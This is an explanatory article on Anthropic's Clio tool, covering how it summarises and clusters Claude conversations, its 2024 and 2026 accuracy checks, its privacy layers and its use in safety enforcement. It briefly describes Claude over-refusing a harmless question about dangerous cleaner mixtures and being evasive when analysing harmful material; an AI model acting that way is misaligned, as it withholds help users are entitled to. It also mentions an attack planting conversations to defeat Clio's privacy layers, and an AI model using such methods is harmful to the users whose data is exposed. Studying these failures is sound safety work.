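# Anthropic's Clio: what analysis of Claude conversations has contributed to safeguards

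## What is Clio, and what problem was it built to solve?

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", is a tool that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, uses to find out what people do with Claude. Claude summarises each conversation in a large sample, Clio groups conversations with similar summaries into clusters, and Claude then gives each cluster a title and a short description. Staff who use Clio for research see the clusters and their sizes, but never the conversations. Anthropic introduced the tool on December 12, 2024, in a blog post, *Clio* (2024), which compared it to Google Trends, a service that charts what the public searches for without exposing any individual's searches.

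Anthropic uses Clio for research and for safety enforcement. In a research run, Clio applies all the steps that remove identifying material, and Anthropic can publish the results, such as a ranking of the most common tasks. In a safety run, staff look for people who are breaking the rules. Some of the privacy steps are off, and a small number of authorised employees can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this as "a different version of Clio". Almost all public information about either use comes from Anthropic's own papers, posts and employees.

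### The safeguards around a chatbot

Some people will use any public chatbot for fraud, spam or harassment. A company's defences start with written rules, which in Anthropic's case are its Usage Policy. According to *Clio*, the research paper behind the blog post (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the policy forbids political campaigning, sexually explicit content and coordinated abuse, in which many accounts act together against the rules. To enforce its rules, Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a racist leaflet.

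Refusal training sometimes fails because people disguise what they want or keep rephrasing until something works. Anthropic therefore runs safety classifiers alongside Claude. These are separate models that check what users write and what Claude answers, either before or after the answer reaches the user. They can block a conversation or flag it.

Human investigators work alongside the classifiers. In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic described their work as a safety net for harms that its automated detection had missed. One case shows why people are needed. A user had Claude tidy up a web-scraping toolkit and improve its search features, which an honest programmer might also want. Only the wider context pointed to an attempt to get into security cameras with leaked passwords. Anthropic banned the account.

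Classifiers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless conversation that a classifier flags. Anthropic found this happening to job seekers who asked Claude to improve their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of the personal details that also appear when someone is tracking another person. A false negative is a rule-breaking conversation that a classifier misses, such as one in which a user asks Claude to translate a sexually explicit passage. Over-refusal is an error by Claude rather than the classifier, as when someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix so they can keep them apart, and Claude declines to answer. The distinction matters because an engineer would fix a false positive by changing the classifier and an over-refusal by changing how Claude is trained or instructed.

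A false negative does not always lead to harm. Tamkin and colleagues note that Claude may have refused the request anyway, or another classifier may have caught it. False positives can overwhelm a system even when the classifier is good. In a hypothetical set of a million conversations, 1,000 break the rules, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce the number of wrong flags, but it would also miss more of the 1,000 conversations that break the rules.

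### Searching without knowing what to look for

Before releasing a model, a company tests it with methods such as evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Tamkin and colleagues call such assessments valuable but limited, since they "can only test for issues we think to look for".

Classifiers share much of this weakness. Their designers choose a category of harm, describe it or collect examples of it, and build a model to recognise it. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) explained that trust and safety teams usually set up tools that flag particular keywords or try to predict malicious uses. Anthropic calls this approach "top-down", and it has no keyword or category for misuse that nobody predicted.

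A classifier that judges conversations one at a time can also miss abuse that is visible only across many of them. For example, asking Claude for a list of search keywords breaks no rule, and a single request looks like it came from a small business owner with a website. But if many automated accounts ask for keywords on the same subject, they may well be part of a spam operation.

Clio starts with the conversations people have had and groups them by similarity before anyone decides what counts as suspicious. Tamkin and colleagues describe how an analyst might open a broad group called "Writing", notice an unexpectedly large cluster titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation, or getting web pages to rank highly), and mark it for review as a possible violation. The cluster would stand out because of its size and odd title, without anyone having to write a test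 for SEO spam first.

Anthropic calls this "bottom-up" discovery, which is fair, though the search still has starting assumptions. Staff choose which conversations to include and which question, called a facet, Claude answers about each one. The facet determines how conversations are grouped, so grouping them by topic produces different clusters from grouping them by the user's style of prompting. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, and ran Clio on those. The search was open-ended, but only within a subject that staff were already worried about. A person then has to notice from a cluster's title that something is wrong.

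So the method requires less foresight than a test or a classifier, though it still requires some. Tamkin and colleagues present it as a complement to pre-release testing and expect each to inform the other, with patterns from real use suggesting what the next round of tests and safeguards should cover.

### Why Anthropic did not simply read the conversations

Anthropic has the conversations it wants to understand, but Tamkin and colleagues list four obstacles to having employees read a good sample of them.

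Privacy comes first on their list. People tell Claude about their illnesses, their money and their employers' plans, and a company that browsed these conversations would lose their trust. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge, reports that Deep Ganguli, who leads the research team that built Clio, said one could have a lot of insight with no privacy, or a lot of privacy with no insight. Clio is an attempt to balance the two, and Anthropic consulted outside civil society groups about where that balance should lie.

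Reading conversations is also hard on reviewers because it is repetitive and some of the content is distressing. Clio removes most of this work, but designated staff still read conversations when a safety run finds a suspicious cluster.

Volume is also a problem. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that users send Claude millions of messages a day. A person who spent one minute on each of 100,000 conversations would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. The paper estimates that running the same number through Clio costs $48.81 in model fees.

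Commercial secrecy is a different kind of obstacle, because it concerns publishing the results. Competitors can learn from usage data who a company's customers are and what they want, so providers have a reason to keep the data private even when the public would benefit from seeing it. Clio doesn't remove that reason. Anthropic, which decides each time what to release, published a list of the most common uses of Claude anyway, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that doing so could hurt the company commercially.

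Outsiders who wanted to know how people use chatbots had to rely on public datasets. The best known is WildChat, about a million conversations that researchers collected by offering free access to two of OpenAI's models. Free access attracts a particular set of users. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found a large share of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, quite unlike the leading tasks on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Researchers could therefore use public data to try out a method, but they could learn little from it about what Claude's users were doing, and nothing about which of them were abusing it.

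### From internal tool to Anthropic Insights

Members of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people and society, built Clio. Ganguli started the team alone. Around Claude's launch in March 2023, by Field's account, the team relied on tests before release and tried to anticipate how people would use the product. Thousands and later millions of people began using Claude, and the team had no way to see what they were using it for. Alex Tamkin proposed the idea for Clio and built a first version with Ganguli. Miles McCain built the version that could handle large samples. Field counted nine people on the team in December 2025, in a company of more than 2,000.

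A different group, the Safeguards team (called Trust and Safety in the 2024 paper), writes and enforces the Usage Policy. In a safety run, its staff review the clusters, investigate the accounts behind suspicious ones and decide whether to remove those accounts. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automated action based on Clio's clusters alone. McCain told Field that before the 2024 elections, Societal Impacts built the infrastructure and ran occasional analyses, and the safety staff used the results to set their priorities. When a research run surfaces violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated data, but not the conversations, to Safeguards.

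Anthropic was using Clio before it announced the tool publicly. The announcement mentions a network of spam accounts that the company identified in late September 2024, about eleven weeks before the post and the paper appeared. After publication, Anthropic regularly used Clio to research how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, released in early 2025, studied which occupational tasks people bring to Claude. Techzine reported that it drew on more than four million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. In April 2025, Anthropic listed Clio among the techniques its investigators had used in the misuse cases it published.

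These early studies covered consumers. Field reported that in September 2025 the team published its first analysis of how businesses use Claude through the API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software. A later project, listed on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, examined millions of interactions with AI agents, through the API and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to learn how much independence people allow them. According to Field, teams across Anthropic were using Clio by the end of 2025, and an internal chat channel posted automatic notices of what each team was doing with it.

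On March 11, 2026, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, a new research arm under co-founder Jack Clark that took in Societal Impacts and two other teams, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. On August 24, the company added a notice to the original blog post saying that Clio was now called Anthropic Insights. Two days later, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described a pilot in which three outside research groups had designed their own studies for the tool and Anthropic's staff had collected the data for them.

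## How does Clio turn conversations into clusters, and how accurate are they?

Clio compares conversations through Claude's summaries of them. A second model turns the summaries into numbers, and an algorithm groups the conversations whose numbers are close together. The 2024 version used the small and cheap Claude 3 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts and most of its settings. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the current prompts are substantially the same.

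### Drawing the sample and summarising it

Staff can sample conversations in two ways. They can pick conversations at random, which gives short and long ones the same chance of selection. Or they can pick Claude's replies at random and keep the conversation each reply came from, which makes a conversation with twenty replies roughly twenty times as likely to be selected as a conversation with one. For its 2024 ranking of common uses, Anthropic drew a million conversations at random, so the figure of about 10% for web and mobile app development is a share of conversations, counting long and short ones equally. For its comparison of languages, it drew replies, which gave long sessions more weight in the resulting sample of about 2.3 million conversations.

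Staff can also narrow the sample before the analysis begins, either by searching for particular text or by having Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. The question for the 2024 election runs covered conversations that touched on the subject "even if only loosely".

Clio next extracts the facets. A program can compute some without AI, such as the number of turns in a conversation. For others, Claude reads the transcript and answers a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Anthropic tells Claude to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details, and to "assume neither good nor bad faith". Because the answers are all in English, Spanish and Japanese conversations about the same subject can end up in the same cluster.

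When the answer is a number or one of a fixed set of categories, Clio counts the answers. It clusters only free-text answers, such as a summary of the request. From then on Clio works only with the summaries, so anything Claude leaves out of a summary can't affect which cluster the conversation is placed in.

### Grouping the summaries

An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. Developers train these models to place texts with similar meanings close together, so "fix a loop in my script" and "debug a Python program" should be near each other even though they share almost no words.

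Clio's embedding model is all-mpnet-base-v2, a publicly available model separate from Claude, and the grouping that follows uses ordinary statistics. The blog post by Tamkin and colleagues describes the whole process as "powered entirely by Claude", which is true only in the sense that no human analyst takes part. The difference has some practical importance because a better version of Claude would not correct the embedding model's mistakes. *RAILS* (2026), a paper about grouping customer-support tickets, describes such mistakes as carrying through to every later stage with no way to recover.

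Clio groups the points with k-means, a standard algorithm. Staff choose the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for the division into k clusters that makes this quantity as small as possible:

J = Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

Here x is the point for one summary, μ(x) is the centre of its cluster (the average position of the cluster's points), and the sum runs over every summary. K-means groups the summaries to keep the sum of the squared distances between each summary and its cluster's centre small.

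For example, suppose k is 2 and four points lie on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10. If 1 and 2 form one cluster and 9 and 10 form the other, the centres are 1.5 and 9.5. Every point is half a unit from its centre, so the squared distances total 4 × 0.25 = 1. If 1 is alone and the other three points form a cluster, their centre is 7 and the squared distances total 25 + 4 + 9 = 38, so the first division is far better.

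With hundreds of thousands of points, a computer can't try every division, so it starts with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. Then it moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The total squared distance between points and their centres never rises, but the process can stop at a division that isn't the best, and different starting centres can lead to different results.

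K-means puts every summary into exactly one cluster, including a summary that lies halfway between two clusters or resembles nothing else in the sample. It also returns k clusters whether or not there are k distinct topics. Tamkin and colleagues found that it worked "surprisingly well" even though they think of conversations as a continuum. On that view, the algorithm could have drawn many of the boundaries between neighbouring topics elsewhere.

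Anthropic adjusts the number of clusters, k, to the sample size, and k can reach many thousands. It keeps the exact values secret because they could reveal how much coordinated activity would fit inside a larger cluster without forming its own. The choice of k therefore limits how small an operation Clio can bring to an analyst's attention, and outsiders do not know that limit.

### Naming and arranging the clusters

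To title a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries picked at random from it and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to its centre. The summaries from other clusters help Claude find what is distinctive about this one. Claude then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. In a cluster of 5,000 conversations, the title is based on 1% of the cluster's summaries. In a research run, Clio drops clusters that fall below the aggregation threshold or contain private details.

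A list of several thousand cluster titles is too long to read, so Clio groups the clusters into a hierarchy. The number of categories shrinks at each level by the same ratio, (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)), where n_base is the number of clusters at the bottom, n_top is the number of categories at the top and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels in all, the ratio is one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

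Since the cluster titles and descriptions may not all fit into one prompt, Clio first uses k-means again to group the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates across neighbourhoods, and assigns every cluster to the best-fitting category. Clio shuffles the list of categories for each assignment so their order doesn't affect the choice. Claude then renames each category to reflect its contents. Tamkin and colleagues also tried standard algorithms for building hierarchies and judged the results worse.

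Analysts can view the clusters as a tree, opening a broad category to see the clusters inside it, or as a map that places similar clusters close together. They can colour the map by another facet to see, for example, where Spanish is common or where Claude often refuses. A side panel breaks a selected cluster down by language or length and charts how its make-up has changed over time. A separate method produces the map by reducing the 768 dimensions to two, and this does not affect which conversations belong to which cluster.

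Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81: $45.00 to read and summarise the conversations, $3.75 to title the clusters, and $0.06 to build the hierarchy. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and that Claude answers one question about each. Longer conversations would cost more. Further questions would too, because Claude has to reread the transcript for each one.

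### One conversation from start to finish

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with several conversations from WildChat. In one, a player asks why "my crew in roblox jailbreak" would want to play ranked three-against-three matches while the top crews are online. Jailbreak is a cops-and-robbers game on Roblox, a platform for user-made games, but "jailbreaking" is also the usual term for tricking an AI model into ignoring its rules. A filter for that word would flag this message, and a reviewer would have to open it to learn that it was about a game.

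Claude's summary describes a request for reasons why a crew "in the game Jailbreak" might want ranked matches against top crews, beyond improving their skills. The embedding model places this summary near others about competitive games, and k-means puts it in a cluster titled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". One level up, the category is "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", and at the top it is "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

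Clio put the conversation in a sensible cluster, although the summary has two errors. Claude kept the name of the game, despite the instruction to leave out proper nouns. It also changed the question slightly, from playing while the top crews are online to playing against them. The cluster is broad enough that neither error mattered here.

Each higher level loses more detail. Someone who saw only the top-level category would not know that the conversation was about a game or that it asked for advice. In an even vaguer example from the same run, a question about the philosophy of knowledge and one about the memory use of graphics chips both end up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst looking for something unexpected therefore has to search the lowest level, which may have thousands of titles.

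### How Anthropic tested the pipeline in 2024

Anthropic tested the 2024 version by having people check samples of its work on real conversations. It also ran the pipeline on synthetic conversations, which Claude had written to order, so that staff knew the right answers in advance. These are the results that Tamkin and colleagues report:

| Test | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
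|---|---|---|
| Summaries that reviewers judged accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster titles that reviewers judged accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Higher-level titles that reviewers judged accurate | 95% | 99% |
| Synthetic conversations that reached the right category | 94% | 84% |

The concerning conversations in the first three rows are real ones that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, while those in the last row are synthetic conversations about harmful subjects.

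Reviewers read 200 conversations, half random and half flagged, and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate overall. Each half had 100 conversations, so the figures are approximate. A score of 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 86% to 97%. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. This might help an investigator, but it makes a sample of conversations look somewhat worse than it is.

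Reviewers then checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle. For example, a cluster about analysing business case studies might contain a request to analyse a stock. When reviewers faulted the title of a cluster of flagged conversations, it was usually for describing the harm too generally. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this review because it used private conversations.

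These checks looked at each step separately, and errors can build up from one step to the next. For the synthetic test, staff wrote 20 broad categories of ordinary requests, such as financial planning. Claude divided these into narrower subjects and wrote 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages, varying the length and tone. Staff made a second set of 19,488 conversations in the same way from 18 categories of harmful requests, such as questions about making illegal drugs. Clio summarised and clustered each set without seeing the categories, then received the list and assigned each cluster to a category. It put 94% of the ordinary conversations and 84% of the harmful ones in the right category. Random guessing would have been right for 5% of the ordinary conversations.

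Tamkin and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. Claude can be evasive about harmful material, which probably made it worse at analysing these conversations. Claude had also written the conversations, and the same evasiveness probably lowered their quality. Finally, some of the harmful categories overlap, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Anthropic did not measure how much each cause contributed. If the test data was badly written, Clio might do better on real conversations, but evasive analysis would also affect the safety runs where accuracy matters most. The manual review points towards badly written test data, because Claude summarised real flagged conversations at least as accurately as random ones.

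Both scores also measure only whether Clio put each conversation in the right broad category, not whether it chose the right cluster within that category. The average category contained about a thousand conversations, so the scores are weak evidence of how well Clio separates out a group of thirty. Anthropic also scored the ordinary and harmful sets separately, so the 84% measures how well Clio tells one kind of harm from another. It doesn't measure how well Clio finds a few harmful conversations among many ordinary ones, which matters more for enforcement.

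Performance across languages was even. On the ordinary set, accuracy ranged from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English.

When Clio generated its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but some were odd. For example, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues call this kind of result valid but suboptimal. It would be a serious problem for an analyst who wants to know how much people discuss geopolitics, because they would have no reason to look for those conversations under that title.

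### What Anthropic learned by 2026

Anthropic wrote guidance on interpreting Clio's output for the three outside groups in its 2026 pilot, which came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then published the guidance, which is more cautious than the 2024 results might suggest. Anthropic asks researchers to treat cluster titles and descriptions as Claude's interpretations of the conversations, not as objective measurements.

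Anthropic warns against questions that force an answer. If a researcher has Claude criticise its own behaviour in every conversation, Claude will find something to criticise each time, however trivial. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, the facet is users' attitudes to running. Claude might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers sitting down and therefore dislikes running. Clio would then group such guesses into a cluster that looked like a finding.

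The remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select the relevant conversations first and cluster only those. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study of 249,834 conversations, used both methods. Claude could answer "not applicable" when asked how it had taught the user something. It also first identified the conversations in which something had gone wrong, then described what the problem was.

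Titles also tend to make things sound worse than they are. Anthropic wrote the prompts to favour recall over precision, preferring that Claude describe some harmless conversations as concerning rather than overlook harmful ones. In the prompts, Anthropic gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as an example of a good title. It also tells Claude, for building the hierarchy, that clusters that "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This preference is in tension with the instruction in the same prompts to assume neither good nor bad faith.

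When Anthropic asks Claude to describe harms, Claude tends to name one even if it is minor, so a cluster's title can exaggerate what the summaries contain. For example, guidance on a legal question may become "uncredentialed legal advice", agreeing with a user may become "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence". Titles also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so a typical conversation is often milder than the title suggests. Anthropic therefore advises strongly against using such clusters to measure how common a harm is.

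The 2024 accuracy figures come from clusters based on the topic of a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that the 2024 paper did not validate facets that have Claude judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. Whether Claude was overconfident is a matter of opinion, while a conversation's topic is usually plain from the text. The finding that 97% of conversations fitted their clusters therefore can't support a claim about how often Claude flatters people.

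Cluster sizes are uncertain too. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, because Claude words its summaries slightly differently each time and k-means can divide the data differently. One topic may split into several clusters if Claude describes the same behaviour in several ways, while several small topics may end up in one cluster. Clio also merges some clusters that are too small to meet the aggregation threshold, so a cluster may combine largely unrelated activities.

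Averaging several runs would reduce this randomness but would not correct a bias that affects every run, such as the preference for titles that describe harm. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how much AI analyses of customer feedback vary between runs, makes the general point that a repeatable result can still contain a systematic error.

Clio gives each conversation a single description and assigns it to a single cluster, but Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone asks for a recipe and then for help with a phishing email, one of the two requests may not be counted.

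### Why a badly worded question is hard to catch

All of this depends on the question Claude answers, and small changes in wording can put conversations in the wrong categories. Researchers would ordinarily notice such errors by reading a few of the conversations, but nobody can do that in a research run, so the errors are hard to catch, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its own researchers address this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers.

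For each facet, Shao and colleagues at Stanford labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. With the first-draft definitions, the labels agreed only 56% of the time. The researchers then sharpened the definitions until Claude matched them on every conversation in the sample. That is a sensible way to improve a question, but the final 100% doesn't measure accuracy, because they had tuned the wording to those same conversations. The sample is also so small that, even on ten new conversations, Claude would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts on a question it answers correctly 75% of the time.

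Shao and colleagues next ran their questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied. They used a score that is 0 when every conversation gets the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly, and four of their main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80. Claude's answers therefore varied, though they could still have been wrong. On some five-point scales Claude kept choosing 3, so the researchers switched to six-point scales, which have no middle option.

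WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's own traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude's users. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had led to misleading descriptions. Its staff had been reading every cluster before release and evidently saw that this facet looked wrong, but a mistake that produced plausible titles would be much harder to notice.

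### What a cluster can support

A topic cluster, such as the one Anthropic reports on dream interpretation, is good evidence that people use Claude for roughly what its title describes. Reviewers found almost all such titles accurate, and a cluster in a research run must include more than a minimum number of accounts.

Claims about how common something is need more support. Anthropic recommends having Claude sort every conversation into fixed categories and using the free-form clusters only to see what each category contains. For instance, Shao and colleagues defined four levels of how much was at stake in a task and reported that 12% of the conversations they could classify were at the highest level. That figure still depends on Claude's judgement, but the definition is public, so another study could apply it. Comparing the sizes of two free-form clusters, or of similar clusters from March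 and April, is much less reliable because a difference of a percentage point or two might only mean that k-means placed a boundary differently.

A cluster title that describes wrongdoing is a reason to investigate. Tamkin and colleagues regard Clio's output as preliminary and want further validation before anyone bases a decision on it. In a safety run, staff can check a title by reading the conversations behind it, but they can't do this in a research run.

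## What protects users' privacy, and what changes when Clio is used for safety?

In a research run, four steps that Anthropic calls privacy layers keep personal details from the staff who look at the clusters. Claude first leaves private details out of each conversation's summary. Clio then drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. Claude describes the remaining clusters, again leaving out private details. Finally, Claude grades each description for privacy, and Clio deletes the clusters that fail. Safety runs skip the second and fourth steps.

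Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person, a small number of people or a specific organisation. Their examples include a village of 100 people and a business with 15. A request to design a logo for the only bakery in a named hamlet would therefore count as private, even if the user never mentioned a person.

### The four layers

Claude must leave certain details out of the summaries, including locations, phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns, but it sometimes misses one, as the Roblox example showed. Details that Claude removes here can't reappear in a cluster's description, and the other three layers may still catch those it misses.

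The aggregation thresholds require each cluster to have a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations. Without the account minimum, a cluster could appear that consisted entirely of one novelist's 600 conversations with Claude about the same book. Someone with many accounts is still counted once for each account.

The third layer is Claude's description of the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues write that they instruct Claude to leave out identifying details, but the fixed part of their published prompt has no such instruction. It may be in the part that varies by facet, which they mostly omitted. The prompt does require a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two, which should keep out a detail that only one user mentioned.

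For the audit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each cluster's name and description on this scale:

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example from the paper, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or a very small group | A request for help with a CV, with the CV attached |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | Someone among a few thousand people | An invitation to visit family in Springfield, Ohio |
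| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | An analogy to explain lists and sets in Python |

Tamkin and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as acceptable. Higher scores mean that people are harder to identify, not that the subject is less sensitive. In the auditor's prompt, an example describing a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 because it could be about anyone, while a request for help with a named bubble-tea shop's website gets a 2.

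These protections don't provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy, as k-anonymity and differential privacy do. K-anonymity requires each person's record to look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the published result, usually by adding random noise. Tamkin and colleagues considered both difficult to apply to free text, so they used several imperfect layers of protection and measured how much private information got through.

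Three of those layers depend on Claude recognising private information. If Claude doesn't realise that an ordinary-looking phrase is the name of a small firm, it may miss the name in the summary, the description and the audit. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures could be correlated in this way. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio with planted conversations written to defeat several layers at once.

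### The 2024 privacy test

To test the layers, Anthropic had the auditor grade the data at three points in a run on 5,000 conversations. It rated about 10% of the raw conversations 1 or 2, meaning that they contained private information. After Claude had summarised them, the figure was about 1.5%, or roughly 75 summaries. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored 3 or lower. (Tamkin and colleagues give the sample as 5,000 in the text, but their table of experiments lists 25,000 conversations for the same test.)

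The summaries therefore removed most of the private information. The test is less informative about the other layers, because Anthropic didn't measure the effects of the thresholds and the cluster descriptions separately. It is also unclear whether the final grades were given before or after the audit deleted anything. If they were given before, the audit had nothing to delete, whereas grades given afterwards couldn't include any 1s or 2s because the same auditor would already have removed them.

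Tamkin and colleagues describe the remaining private information as "undetectable", but the strength of that claim depends on how many clusters they checked, which they don't report. Their cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster. At that ratio, 5,000 conversations would produce about 50 clusters, and finding no leaks in 50 clusters is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. With 25,000 conversations and 250 clusters, the limit would be about 1.2%. A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so even a 1.2% rate could mean dozens of leaks.

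The result also depends on the auditor, which Anthropic tested on 1,237 examples. Of these, 607 were real, harmless cluster descriptions, and 630 were descriptions to which staff and AI models had added fictional private details. The auditor classified 98% correctly, so it made about 25 mistakes, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many of these were missed leaks. They also tested it only on cluster descriptions, so the auditor's 10% figure for raw conversations is less certain.

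### How big does a cluster have to be?

Tamkin and colleagues did not publish figures for the thresholds in 2024. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison blogged that the goal was for every cluster to have at least 1,000 users. His post drew on the paper and a video interview with four members of the team.

Anthropic published lower minimums nine months later. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) required at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts for each cluster that Claude had described in its own words. For counts in fixed categories, such as the number of conversations in one country about one task, it required only 15 conversations and five accounts. The requirement is probably lower for these counts because they contain no new text from Claude, so they are less likely to include a personal detail.

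The 250-account minimum is a quarter of the figure Willison reported. He may have been describing a goal that Anthropic never adopted as a rule, or Anthropic may set different minimums for different studies. Annamalai and colleagues mention 50 conversations, but only as an example of a possible minimum.

In its appendix on the 2026 pilot, Anthropic mentions "a minimum number" of conversations or accounts but does not give the figure. It plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies, after outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In addition to the automated privacy protections, staff read every cluster in the pilot before release, partly to check for privacy problems.

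### What changes in a safety run

The same protections would hinder enforcement. Suppose one person runs 40 accounts that produce spam. With a threshold of 250 accounts, Clio would delete the cluster containing them or merge it with others. If the spam promoted a particular company and Claude's description included the company's name, the audit would delete the cluster for identifying an organisation. Even if the cluster survived, staff could do little about it without knowing which accounts were involved.

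Tamkin and colleagues therefore turn off the thresholds and the audit in safety runs and keep the link between clusters and accounts:

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leaves private details out of summaries and descriptions | Yes | Apparently yes; Anthropic mentions no change |
| Aggregation thresholds | On | Off |
| Audit of cluster descriptions | On | Off |
| Staff can trace a cluster to accounts | No | Yes |
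| Who can see the results | Researchers, and the public if Anthropic publishes them | A few authorised staff |
| Staff can read the conversations | No | Yes, a few designated staff |

The claim that Clio's output contains no private information therefore applies only to research runs. Anthropic's 2024 test didn't measure what safety runs reveal, and judging them by the same standard would make little sense because their purpose is to identify accounts.

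In both kinds of run, Clio processes the raw conversations in a restricted environment. In a research run, only the clusters leave that environment. Clio's "traces" feature opens example conversations from a cluster. Anyone at Anthropic can use traces on public or synthetic data, but only employees with an authorised business need, such as members of the Safeguards team, can use it on users' conversations.

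Anthropic lets staff read conversations for enforcement, and a small number of employees may also read them to audit its safety systems. Tamkin and colleagues cite this rule when they describe the manual check of Claude's summaries. Some employees therefore did read conversations to find out whether Clio worked, although nobody reads them in a research run.

### From a suspicious cluster to a banned account

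A safety investigation starts when someone on the Safeguards team sees a cluster that suggests a violation, such as Tamkin and colleagues' example, "incite hateful behavior". The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Staff may run Clio again on a narrower set of conversations, or designated reviewers may read some of the conversations in a secure environment. They then examine the accounts involved and decide whether to remove them.

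Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic generally doesn't remove people for a single violation of its ban on sexually explicit content. It did remove a network of accounts that produced such content, because the accounts were acting together. Clio can show that many accounts are making similar requests, but investigators still have to work out whether the same people are behind them.

Anthropic's 2024 commitment not to take automated action based solely on clusters matters because Clio puts some conversations in the wrong cluster. At an error rate of 3%, automatically banning everyone in a cluster of 1,000 conversations could punish people for about 30 conversations on other subjects. Some of the correctly grouped conversations could also be innocent. A novelist and a propagandist might both ask Claude for a hateful speech, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't definitively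 determine what a user intends.

However, the commitment was limited. Anthropic said it applied "at this time", and the word "solely" would still allow an automated system that combines clusters with other evidence. Tamkin and colleagues didn't rule out automated action, but wrote that it would need more rigorous analysis and human oversight. Anthropic's help page on Clio doesn't mention the commitment.

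Research runs can also lead to enforcement. The aggregated results that Anthropic passes to the Safeguards team don't identify any accounts, but the team learns from them what to look for and has the access needed to search for the same activity in a safety run.

### Whose conversations Clio covers

The research results in the 2024 paper came only from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans. Tamkin and colleagues left out the Team and Enterprise plans, which Anthropic sells to organisations, and all API customers. At the time, safety runs also included part of the first-party API traffic (requests from customers who buy access directly from Anthropic), though the company kept those results internal. Both kinds of run excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data.

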